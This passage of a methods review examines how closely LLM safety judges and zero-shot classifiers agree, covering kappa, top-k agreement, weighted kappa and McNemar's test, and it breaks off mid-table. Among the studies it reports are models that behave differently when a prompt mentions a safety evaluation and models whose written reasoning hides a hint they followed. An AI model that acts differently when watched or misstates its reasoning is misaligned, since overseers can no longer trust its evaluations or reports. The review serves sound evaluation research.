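The average agreement over the shuffles is the expected agreement. For top-k agreement, it converges on the sum given above, because each of A's first choices is equally likely to be paired with each of B's rankings. For top-k overlap, it also preserves patterns in B's lists, such as always listing property violation next to fraud. The share of shuffles with at least as much agreement as the real pairing shows how easily chance could have produced the result. With thousands of items, though, even agreement slightly above chance will be higher than in every shuffle,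 so the corrected value is still needed to show how large the agreement is.

Shuffling items one by one treats them as independent, and they often aren't. The 31 cases in *Who Gets Named* came from only 11 prompts, and once the paper accounted for this, the interval around its 45.2% ran from 17.4% to 71.4%. When several responses answer the same prompt, a researcher can restrict the shuffling to responses to that prompt. This tests whether the judges agree more than differences between prompts would explain.

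The level of agreement expected by chance depends on which shared preferences the baseline accounts for. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and people each picked out a fifth of the sentences in a document. Random picks would share 20%. Two models shared 62.3%, but their expected agreement was 42.0% given the position and length of the sentences they favoured. These two preferences therefore account for about half of the models' excess over random picking. Two human readers shared 29.2%, compared with an expected 25.2%.

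Correcting for each system's preferences doesn't always lower agreement much. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) asked three AI systems to recommend brands, and all three had the same top brand on 57.2% of 250 queries. If each system had named its usual brands regardless of the query, all three would have agreed on 5.9%.

### Yes-or-no labels and severity scores

With two labels, top-2 agreement is always 100%, even when one judge's verdict is "safe" and the other's is "unsafe". Expected agreement is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) discusses classifiers that may return several labels, and describes one that always returns every label as "very accurate, but completely uninformative". Three labels are hardly better, because if guard models sort texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, top-2 overlap is always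 100% and top-2 agreement is 67% by chance.

For severity scores, the natural substitute for top-k agreement is within-one agreement, the share of items on which two scores differ by at most one point. On a five-point scale, 5 of the 25 possible pairs of scores are equal and 8 differ by one, so two judges who score independently and use all five scores equally often agree within one point on 13/25, or 52%, of items by chance. On a scale from 0 to 10 the chance level is only 26%, which makes within-one agreement hard to compare across scales. The chance level also rises when most outputs are harmless. If both judges independently give a 1 to 80% of the outputs and divide the rest equally among the other four scores, the chance level on the five-point scale is 74.5%.

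Another substitute is to merge categories and calculate exact agreement on the merged ones. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge sorted chatbot answers by what happened to the chatbot's original claim after a user disagreed. On answers where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time with four categories and 85.2% with two (the chatbot kept the claim or dropped it). If the categories were equally common, chance agreement would be 25% and 50%, and chance-corrected agreement would be 0.27 and 0.70, so most of the improvement would remain after correcting for chance. Chung and colleagues merged 61 specific diagnoses into 19 groups, which raised raw agreement from 67.4% to 80% and kappa from 0.64 to 0.75.

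Merging categories can't lower raw agreement, since labels that matched before still match, but it can lower kappa. Suppose two judges label 100 harmful outputs. Both choose fraud on 40 and violence on another 40. On the other 20, one judge chooses fraud and the other property violation, with each judge choosing fraud ten times. Exact agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.66. Merging fraud with property violation produces perfect agreement. Merging fraud with violence leaves exact agreement at 80% but lowers kappa to −0.11, because the only distinction left is between property violation and the merged category, which the judges didn't make reliably.

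### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalised kappa so that some disagreements count as worse than others. Each pair of labels gets a weight from 0 (no credit) to 1 (full credit). Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, give the calculation:

- Observed agreement is the sum, over all pairs of labels, of the pair's weight × the share of items on which the raters gave that pair.
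- Expected agreement is the same sum with the share that independent raters would produce.
- Weighted kappa follows from these two figures by the ordinary kappa formula.

Their example has 200 hypothetical cases and three categories. The raters choose the same category in 70% of cases, and chance alone would produce 47.5%, so ordinary kappa is 0.43. Weighted kappa adds partial credit of 0.44 when the raters split between the first and third categories, 0.67 between the second and third, and zero between the first and second. This credit raises observed agreement to 78.7% and agreement expected by chance to 56.7%, so weighted kappa is 0.51. Leaving expected agreement at 47.5% would give 0.59, which overstates the raters' agreement beyond chance.

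Within-one agreement and merged categories are both special cases that give a weight of 1 to any pair that counts as a match and 0 to the rest. Linear and quadratic weights are also common for severity scores. Linear weights subtract the same amount of credit for each point of difference, and quadratic weights subtract credit in proportion to the square of the difference. On a five-point scale, scores one point apart get 0.75 under linear weights and 0.94 under quadratic weights.

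The choice can decide the result. Suppose that judge A gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and judge B's score is always exactly one point higher:

| What earns credit | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores only | 0% | 19% | −0.23 |
| Linear weights | 75% | 63% | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weights | 94% | 78% | 0.71 |
| Any scores within one point | 100% | 56% | 1.00 |

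Each row correctly describes the same scores. The judges order the outputs identically, which is all that matters for finding the worst ones. But if a score of 4 or more counts as harmful, the harm rate is 25% under judge A and 50% under judge B, so a kappa of 1.00 would be a poor reason to substitute one judge for the other.

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) also applies weights to sets of labels, in a task where annotators could attach several labels to a toxic post. If one annotator chooses "fearspeech" and the other chooses both "fearspeech" and "hatespeech", the pair gets one third credit. The same pair would get half credit under a weighted version of the *Essential-Web* measure and full credit under the main, unweighted version. *Essential-Web* found that weighting reduced the large swings in kappa, but reported the unweighted version because the choice didn't affect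 any of its decisions.

### Comparing whole rankings

Top-k measures ignore the order within the top k and everything below it. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues proposed in 2010, compares two rankings at every depth and gives the top ranks more weight. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

(1 − p) × the sum, over depths d = 1, 2, 3 ..., of p^(d−1) × (labels shared by the two top-d lists) / d

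p is the probability that an imaginary reader continues from one rank to the next, so a low p concentrates the weight on the top ranks. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

The two models' rankings of the bank message differ only in the order of the first two categories. The lists share nothing at depth 1 and everything from depth 2 on, so their rank-biased overlap equals p. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.90, only slightly above the average of 0.86 for two random rankings of four labels. For m labels, the chance average is (1 − p^m) / (m(1 − p)). With 10 labels it is 0.65 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.5. Rank-biased overlap therefore needs a correction for chance as much as top-k overlap does, and the shuffling test works for it too.

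Rank-biased overlap can handle partial rankings, such as those of a classifier that drops every category below a threshold. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) notes that a score from shortened lists is a lower bound, since agreement further down could only raise it. Ties are a more serious problem. Researchers previously had to break them at random or by something arbitrary such as a document's ID, and *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that handling them properly can change scores substantially.

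Ties affect top-k measures as well. An LLM judge that scores ten harm categories often gives nine of them a score of zero. If the software fills the second and third places in the order of the category list, any two such judges share at least one of their top three labels on every item, whatever they put first. The shuffling test detects this, because the overlap is still 100% after shuffling.

### Choosing k or the weights after seeing the data

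Raw top-k agreement can only rise as k grows, so a researcher who is free to choose k can reach almost any target. Correcting for chance removes this automatic increase, but the researcher can still pick the k, weights or merged categories that give the highest agreement. In the example of the judges one point apart, these choices produce corrected values from −0.23 to 1.00. Agreement also depends on which items are included. The three brand recommenders agreed on 57.2% of all queries, but on 67.8% of those for which all three had a top brand.

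It is better to fix k in advance, based on how people will use the labels. For example, k = 2 makes sense if a reviewer will see each judge's two highest-ranked harm categories. If the intended use doesn't suggest a value, a paper can report the corrected agreement for every k, or choose k on half of the items and measure agreement on the other half. The shuffling test can also account for the search over k if it takes the highest corrected agreement across all values of k in each shuffle and compares the real judges' highest figure with those.

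## What comparisons of zero-shot classifiers show

No published study appears to report both Cohen's kappa and top-k agreement for two NLI classifiers on the same texts. The closest evidence either covers other kinds of classifier or measures accuracy instead of agreement. It helps explain why two models might share the same top three labels but differ on their first choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens with NLI models.

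### Three emotion classifiers on Reddit

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, ran three emotion classifiers on 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. Each classifier scores a post for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral content, and assigns the label with the highest score. The classifiers' developers fine-tuned them on texts labelled by emotion, so none is a zero-shot classifier, and none uses NLI.

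On a sample of 60,551 posts, kappa between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the pair and the emotion. When the researchers equalized detection rates, so that the classifiers assigned each emotion about equally often, kappa rose to between 0.09 and 0.43. Agreement on the scores themselves looked better, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.53 to 0.68. The ICC measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between posts rather than between classifiers, and 1 means perfect agreement.

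The ICC isn't a substitute for top-k agreement, although this difference looks like the gap between exact and relaxed agreement. The ICC compares the scores for one emotion across many posts, while top-k agreement compares the order of the emotions within one post. The ICC also seems to describe the average of all three classifiers, since Hemmatian and colleagues present it as evidence of "ensemble-level" reliability. Averages are more reliable than the scores that go into them. If that reading is right, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives an ICC of 0.27 to 0.41 for a single classifier, which is no better than the highest kappas after equalization.

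At least two of the three classifiers chose the same emotion on 77.7% of all posts, and all three did on 24.6%. A pair of classifiers therefore matched on about 42% of posts on average. Agreement between at least two of three is a relaxed measure, and classifiers choosing at random among seven equally likely labels would meet it on 39% of posts.

Ordinary mistakes could account for much of the disagreement. Two of the classifiers scored about 66% on their developers' own tests. If two classifiers were each right 66% of the time and made independent errors spread evenly over the other six labels, they would agree on about 45% of posts.

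### What accuracy figures reveal about two NLI models

Sainz and Rigau (2021), in *Ask2Transformers*, had two NLI models sort 1,540 dictionary definitions into subject areas such as medicine and music. They reported top-k accuracy, the share of definitions for which the correct label was among a model's k highest-ranked labels:

| Model | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *roberta-large-mnli* | 78.4% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
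| *bart-large-mnli* | 61.8% | 79.9% | 87.6% |

The difference between the models shrinks from 17 points to 2 as k grows, because *bart-large-mnli* often ranked the correct label just below its first choice. But this doesn't show how often the two models agreed with each other.

The figures do set limits on agreement. Both models must have put the correct label first on at least 40% of the definitions (78.4 + 61.8 − 100), and only one of them did on at least 17%, so exact agreement was between 40% and 83%. By the same reasoning, both had the correct label in their top three on at least 67% of the definitions, which makes 67% the minimum for top-3 overlap. The gap between exact and relaxed agreement could therefore be large or small.

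Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues, in *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type* (2026), used a DeBERTa-based NLI model and *bart-large-mnli* to decide whether 1,054 rheumatology trials tested a drug. With the labels "drug" and "non-drug", DeBERTa matched the human labels on 88.1% of the abstracts and BART on 84.9%. With only two labels, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so these accuracies are consistent with disagreement on 3% to 27% of the abstracts. The published error rates raise the minimum to 8%, because they imply that DeBERTa labelled about 51% of the abstracts as drug trials and BART about 42%.

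### An NLI model against other kinds of model

Agreement between an NLI model and another kind of classifier can be high. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, used a DeBERTa NLI model to find tweets that played down the threat of COVID-19, a task for which earlier researchers had trained a classifier on hand-labelled tweets. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the two models was 0.84. For yes-or-no labels, MCC equals kappa when both raters give each label at the same rate. The models agreed more with each other than with the human labels, with which their MCCs were between 0.66 and 0.75.

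Agreement can also be very low. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI agent behaves the same way when it runs twice from the same starting point. It uses GPT-4.1 to label pairs of actions as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Four other LLMs gave the same label as GPT-4.1 on 95.0% to 98.0% of sampled pairs, but the NLI model *DeBERTa-v3-large* did so on only 41.6%. These are raw percentages, and the paper gives no kappas.

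Abichandani and colleagues suggest that NLI models learn from ordinary sentences and may not handle tool calls, the structured commands agents use to operate software. The labels also had different meanings in this study than in ordinary NLI. "Contradiction" covered actions that lead to different outcomes, and GPT-4.1 applied it to every sampled pair in which the agent called two different tools. By that definition, booking a hotel contradicts booking a flight. In ordinary NLI, "neutral" would often be the more natural label, so DeBERTa may have been applying a different definition. GPT-4.1 was applying the intended one, since it matched manual labels on 29 of 30 pairs.

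### Four causes of the gap

Near-tied scores are the simplest reason two models can choose different labels but agree at k = 2. Suppose one model scores a news story about a drug company at 0.36 for health and 0.35 for business, and another scores it at 0.35 for health and 0.36 for business. The models choose different labels even though their scores are almost identical, but both have health and business as their top two.

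Near ties should be more common when a text contains little evidence. Indirect support comes from a separate model that Hemmatian and colleagues trained to guess which US state a Reddit user lived in. When they removed place names from the users' posts, the model's top-1 accuracy fell from 75% to 48% and its top-5 accuracy from 91% to 75%, so the correct state was more often ranked second to fifth. A direct test for two classifiers would be to group texts by the difference between each model's two highest scores. If near ties are the main cause of disagreement, most disagreements will be on texts where that difference is small.

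When labels overlap in meaning, two models can disagree even if both are confident. Sainz and Rigau's best system labelled the definition of an audio CD as "Media", while the human label was "Music", and both labels fit. One model could give "Music" a score of 0.8 and another could give "Media" 0.8, with each ranking the other label second. More accurate scores wouldn't settle which label should come first, because that requires a rule for texts that fit both.

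Different base rates are a third cause of disagreement. One of the ISAAC emotion classifiers labelled 83% of posts as neutral. If another labelled only 40% as neutral, the two would disagree on 43% of posts even if they put the posts in the same order from least to most emotional. On many of those posts, the first classifier might rank "neutral" first and "anger" second while the other ranks "anger" first, so they would agree at k = 2.

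ISAAC's equalization separates this cause from the others, but it doesn't separate near ties, overlapping meanings, ordinary errors and differences in training data from one another. Label wording isn't a factor in ISAAC because fine-tuned classifiers don't take label names as input.

Hemmatian and colleagues call the different base rates the primary reason for the low kappas. That seems too strong, since no kappa was above 0.43 even after equalizing the base rates. The same adjustment barely helped with three sentiment tools, although their base rates were also far apart (they labelled 64%, 35% and 20% of posts as negative). Those tools rank the posts differently, and changing the base rates does not change the rankings.

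The fourth cause is label wording. In the rheumatology study, DeBERTa classified 82.5% of abstracts correctly when the labels were "drug intervention" and "non-drug intervention", but only 70.3% when "other" replaced the second label. Its accuracy ranged from 70.3% to 88.1% across the five two-label wordings, so at least 188 of the 1,054 abstracts changed label between the worst wording and the best. BART's accuracy stayed between 84.9% and 86.9%.

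Wording can also affect agreement by changing how often a classifier assigns each label. With "other" as the second label, DeBERTa labelled about 72% of the abstracts as drug trials, according to the published error rates, although only 43% were. One likely reason is that a text can hardly entail the hypothesis that it is about "other".

The template around the label also affects accuracy. In Sainz and Rigau's tests, *roberta-large-mnli* correctly labeled 58.5% of definitions with the template "Domain: [label]" and 81.6% with "The domain of the sentence is about [label]". Accuracy rose to 92.1% when they also split compound labels such as "Art, architecture and archaeology" into separate hypotheses and used the highest score for the compound label.

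Careful paraphrases may affect results less. Burnham tried nine ways of saying that an author supports Donald Trump, and the MCC with human labels only varied from 0.62 to 0.66. Despite their similar accuracy, the nine versions may have given different labels to the same texts. *Unsupervised Ranking and Aggregation of Label Descriptions for Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2022) treated each wording as a separate annotator and combined the resulting labels, which was more accurate than using the baseline wording in every test.

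### Which causes apply to LLM judges

Near ties and overlapping meanings can also affect LLM judges, since neither depends on entailment scoring. They may be harder to notice there, because a judge that names a single harm category doesn't show how close the second one was. But a rubric can specify which category takes priority when two apply. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues suspect that their NLI models repeated the same mistakes under every wording because such models can't use detailed instructions. For example, both NLI models had trouble with trials of food supplements, which Llama 3 8B classified correctly with a detailed prompt.

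Base rates also affect agreement between zero-shot classifiers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automated classifiers, one based on Claude Sonnet, that judged whether models' written reasoning faithfully reflected how they reached their answers. The classifiers agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases, with a kappa of 0.28. On the 2,034 cases that tested for sycophancy, they agreed on 56.5%, with a kappa of 0.06.

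The sycophancy figures suggest that the two classifiers used very different cut-offs. The published statistics imply that one classifier gave a particular label to about 3% of the cases and the other to about 46%. Almost all of the cases in the smaller group were also in the larger one, whereas chance would put fewer than half of them there. Two classifiers would produce this pattern if they ranked the cases similarly but one was much stricter, so moving one classifier's cut-off might remove much of the disagreement.

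Wording carries over only in part. An LLM judge can be sensitive to the phrasing of its rubric, but the trouble with "other" is specific to entailment scoring. So are two further problems:

- **One hypothesis or several.** Suppose an NLI model gives "supports" a score of 0.4, "opposes" 0.3 and "neutral" 0.2. As Burnham points out, the text counts as support if the highest score wins, but not if the researcher tests "supports" alone with a threshold of 0.5.
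- **The threshold itself.** Chausson and colleagues compared their separately tuned thresholds for *bart-large-mnli* with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Tuning raised F1 by 9 points on election tweets and by 6 and 4 points on sentiment and topics. An LLM judge that gives a verdict directly has no such threshold to tune.

The gap between exact agreement and agreement on broader categories can be small for LLM judges. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 572,645 model outputs into five categories by whether they contained reasoning. They chose the same category for 96.92% of the outputs. Merging every category except "explicit reasoning" raised agreement only to 97.30%, so about seven in eight disagreements were about whether an output contained explicit reasoning.

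## Two judges giving yes-or-no safety verdicts

Top-k agreement is meaningless for yes-or-no verdicts, so the closest counterpart to the gap between exact and top-k agreement is the gap between exact agreement and Cohen's kappa.

### Six judges on regulated advice and violence

The most detailed comparison comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who built two sets of requests from an existing safety benchmark. One has 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as predicting a loan applicant's credit score, and the other has 56 requests about more obvious harms, mainly violence and crime. GPT-4o-Mini answered every request, and Google Translate translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The judges were GPT-4o-Mini itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3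 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command A.

These are the English results, with exact agreement averaged over all pairs of judges and Krippendorff's alpha for all six:

| Is the response ... | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
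| supplied with enough warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| supplied with an explanation? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On advice, the judges agreed about equally often on whether a response was safe and whether it explained itself, but alpha was −0.04 for safety and 0.54 for explanations. The other languages gave similar results. Alpha for the safety of advice was slightly below zero in all six, while alpha for refusals in the violence set stayed between 0.89 and 0.93. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical on every criterion, so one set is probably a copying error.)

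The paper also reports how well each judge agreed with the other five, averaged over the languages. On the safety of advice, Gemma gave the same verdict as another judge 84.6% of the time, but its average kappa was only 0.02. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

expected = (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.846 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 84.3%

This estimate is approximate because both inputs are averages, but it leaves almost no agreement beyond chance. On refusals in the violence set, Llama agreed with the others 96.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.93, which implies that only about 52% agreement was expected by chance. Refusals and non-refusals were both common in that set, so judges could not have reached 96.7% by always giving the more common label.

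Claude Haiku was the outlier on advice, matching the other judges only 44.9% of the time. It labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice in regulated fields. The rubric partly supports this reading, since its examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". The other judges may have given that line less weight or judged the guidance good enough. A majority vote would usually have overruled Claude Haiku, which applied the line most strictly.

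Haiku's strictness doesn't explain the low kappas, though. The published averages imply that dropping Haiku raises exact agreement among the judges on the advice responses from 77% to about 93%, but raises average kappa only from 0.06 to about 0.07. The other five judges each flagged only about 4% of the responses, and mostly different ones.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the combination of high agreement and low alpha to imbalanced labels. Imbalance explains why agreement on advice looks high, but not why alpha is much higher for violence. The English figures imply that the judges used the rarer safety label in about 15% of their verdicts on advice and 11% of those on violence. Despite this similar imbalance, alpha was −0.04 for advice and 0.60 for violence, so the judges were much better at picking out the same unsafe responses when the harm was overt.

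Some of these figures are based on very small samples. Eleven percent of 56 violence responses is about six. The alpha of 0.40 for refusals on advice is even less reliable, since it implies the six judges together answered "yes" only three or four times in 1,800 verdicts.

The same contrast appears in each judge's consistency with itself across translations. Haiku had the lowest exact self-consistency on the safety of advice (80%) but the highest alpha reported for that criterion (0.58). Gemma almost always used the same label, so it repeated its verdict 99% of the time but had an alpha of 0.29. In one case, GPT-4o-Mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence with no disclaimer. Gemini called the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, citing the missing disclaimer only for the Hindi.

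### Guard models that cover different harms

Low agreement between judges doesn't always change a study's conclusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether giving a model documents to consult makes its answers less safe. Five open-weight models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Three guard models judged all 6,920 responses.

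The kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard was 0.66, and ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. Given the share of responses each model flagged, these kappas imply exact agreement of about 90% for LlamaGuard and WildGuard and 84% to 86% for the pairs that include ShieldGemma.

The three flagged similar shares overall, but not for the same harms:

| Share flagged as unsafe | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
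|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All 20 kinds of harm | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checked responses against four policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None mentions fraud, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the judges' criteria rather than random error.

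Even so, the trends across models and conditions were generally consistent whichever guard model judged the responses. By majority vote, every answering model gave harmful responses most often when it had a document containing the answer, and least often with random documents. An effect that large can be detected even with a kappa of 0.47. But the consistency applies to averages over 20 kinds of harm, and a study of fraud alone that used ShieldGemma would have found almost no harm under any condition.

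*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models respond differently when a prompt is framed as part of a safety evaluation. A Qwen model judged 5,040 responses from six models, then Llama Guard 3 judged the same responses, and changing the judge changed a finding. Kappa between the two judges ranged from 0.42 on one model's responses to −0.24 on another's, where they agreed less often than chance would predict.

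The judges had different criteria. Qwen was prompted to judge whether the response provided the harmful information. Llama Guard often flagged responses that merely mentioned a dangerous topic, including refusals such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable". It also flagged 45% of the empty responses, before the researchers set the verdicts on those to safe. But Qwen flagged general explanations of lock-picking that Llama Guard passed.

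By both judges' labels, OLMo-3-Instruct gave the fewest harmful responses when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. By Qwen's labels, the effect of this wording on harmful responses differed significantly from OLMo's in three of the four other instruction-tuned models, but by Llama Guard's labels, it did so in only one.

### Five judges on a more balanced set

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher kappas. It tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and audio. Five LLMs judged whether each model had understood the input, whether its response was harmful and whether it had refused. Pairs of judges agreed 89.1% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters, was 0.76.

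The harmful flag was the hardest of the three, with 87.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.72. It also had the most 3–2 votes, at 11.6%, compared with 8.3% for understanding and 9.2% for refusals. The researchers sent all 3–2 votes for human review.

These figures imply an expected agreement of about 55% on the harmful flag, which is what judges would reach by chance if they flagged about a third of the responses. Exact agreement was not much higher than in the two earlier comparisons, but chance explains far less of it:

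| Comparison | Exact agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the other five judges, on whether advice is safe | 84.6% | 84% | 0.02 |
| ShieldGemma and WildGuard, on whether a response is harmful | about 84% | 70% | 0.47 or 0.48 |
| The judges used by Pan and colleagues, on whether a response is harmful | 87.5% | 55% | 0.72 |

The kappa of 0.72 may be somewhat too high, because the published vote counts don't match the published agreement. Five judges form ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 vote and four agree in a 3–2 vote. The judges were unanimous on 65.8% of responses and split 4–1 on 22.6% and 3–2 on 11.6%, which gives an average pairwise agreement of 84.0%, not the published 87.5%. With the same expected agreement, kappa would be about 0.64. That is still far above the kappas in the other two rows, where exact agreement is practically the same.

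### McNemar's test for one-sided disagreement

Kappa was nearly the same for two of the hypothetical pairs of judges who disagreed on 60 of 1,000 responses, even though each judge in one pair flagged 50 responses and, in the other, judge A flagged 80 and judge B flagged 20.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, separates these cases by looking only at the disagreements. If *b* is the number of responses that only judge A flagged and *c* the number that only judge B flagged, the test statistic is:

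(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For the judges with equal flag rates, *b* and *c* are both 30 and the statistic is 0. For the other pair, *b* is 60, *c* is 0 and the statistic is 60. If neither judge were stricter, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* applies the test to its two classifiers of models' written reasoning. The cases come from 12 reasoning models that received a hint pointing to a wrong answer and switched to that answer. The classifiers had to decide whether each model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One was a pipeline that searched for 38 text patterns and passed the cases without a match to a panel of three LLMs. The other was Claude Sonnet 4. Their overall kappa of 0.28 hides large differences between types of hint:

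| Source of the hint | Agreement | Kappa | "Yes" from pipeline only | "Yes" from Sonnet only | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's suggestion (sycophancy) | 56.5% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 | 877.0 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 50.9% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 | 144.9 |
| Improperly obtained information | 82.3% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 | 147.8 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 70.7% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 | 47.6 |
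| Grading code | 80.8% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 | 12.7 |

In nearly all of the disagreements on sycophancy, the pipeline counted the model as acknowledging the hint and Sonnet did not. Typically, the model wrote that a professor had suggested answer B and that its own analysis also led to B. The pipeline counted this because the reasoning mentioned the hint, while Sonnet did not because the model presented its own analysis as the reason for its answer. Both judgments are defensible, but they rely on different definitions of acknowledgment.

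Disagreements on the grading-code hints were split more evenly between the two directions. The classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%), but most of these disagreements cancelled out, so their overall "yes" rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points. Making one classifier stricter would not fix this disagreement. A low McNemar statistic means that two judges have similar "yes" rates, but they may still flag different responses.

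Pooling can also hide the direction of disagreement. Sonnet was the more lenient classifier on metadata hints, where it counted indirect references that the text patterns missed. The pooled statistic, 633, shows that the pipeline returned "yes" more often overall, but not that the direction reversed for metadata hints.

The statistic also grows with the number of cases. The 2.9-point difference on grading-code hints is significant (p < 0.001) mainly because there were so many cases. In small samples, even a large difference can go undetected. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that with 400 paired judgments, the test needs roughly 40 to 50 disagreements to reach significance. The disagreements must also be lopsided: with 45 of them, a split of 30 to 15 passes the 5% threshold, but 29 to 16 just misses it. The difference in rates is therefore worth reporting alongside the test.

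The difference in strictness between the two judges varied by model, which changed how the models ranked. At one extreme, the pipeline gave 30.6 points more "yes" verdicts than Sonnet, and at the other, Sonnet gave 9.1 points more. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings.

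Rankings can be much more stable than that. In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether replies from 26 LLMs broke rules against behaviour such as flattery and failing to disclose being an AI. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

### When kappa is high

Kappa tends to be high when the harm is overt, the criterion is explicit and both labels are common. Refusals in the violence set met all three conditions, so that result can't show which matters most.

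The clearest evidence that the criterion affects agreement comes from a study that changed it while keeping the judges and outputs the same. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment on teams of AI agents. The original judge had flagged agents for stating false facts even when they were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three new judges recorded separately whether each output mentioned the false fact and whether it asserted it. Their kappas with the original judge were 0.65 to 0.72 for "mentioned" but only 0.36 to 0.41 for "asserted". The new judges agreed with one another about equally well on both questions (0.78 and 0.76), so neither was especially hard. Kappa with the original judge was lower for "asserted" because that judge had also flagged outputs that only mentioned the false fact.

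Telling judges what the harm is may also help them agree. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the models under test had to piece together a harmful request from a long text, but the judges received the harmful objective directly and only had to decide how far a response fulfilled it. The three pairs of judges had kappas of 0.92 to 0.93.

The evidence that overt harm raises kappa comes mainly from comparing violence with regulated advice, and only a few of the violence responses were unsafe. Kappa isn't always near zero for subtler harms. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), three LLMs applied specific criteria to replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and their pairwise kappas were 0.51, 0.58 and 0.70.

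Even a single judge labels some outputs differently when its instructions are reworded. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) had the same small Llama model sort 2.46 million outputs by type of behaviour, using three versions of a prompt. The average kappa between versions was 0.75. All three versions gave the same label for 80% of the outputs classed as compliance, 62% of refusals and 48% of safe redirections, in which a model steers the user towards something harmless. The judge was given only the output, and the paper suggests that some of these behaviours are hard to tell apart without the request. A kappa of about 0.7 between two different models is therefore not far below this model's agreement with itself across reworded prompts.

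Balanced labels, by contrast, can raise kappa without any change in how the judges behave. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini Flash 3 on a balanced sample of 80 examples. The two judges' kappa for flagging content as unsafe was 0.72 on models' reasoning and 0.75 on their final responses. A balanced sample helps test whether judges can recognise harm, but the same judges could have a much lower kappa on ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer.

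## Two judges giving severity scores or harm categories

Unlike yes-or-no verdicts, severity scores and harm categories allow near matches. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) reports exact, within-one and verdict agreement for the same two judges, so the three can be compared.

In the study, Bugaud asked five open-weight models for help with harmful acts in seven areas, from human trafficking to the design of surveillance systems. Gemma 3 27B scored each response from 1 to 5 for how much harmful guidance it gave and, separately, for how firmly it refused. Bugaud counted a harm score of 3 or more as compliance. Llama 3.3 70B then scored 140 of the responses again, 20 from each area and none written by Llama itself.

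| | Harm score | Refusal score |
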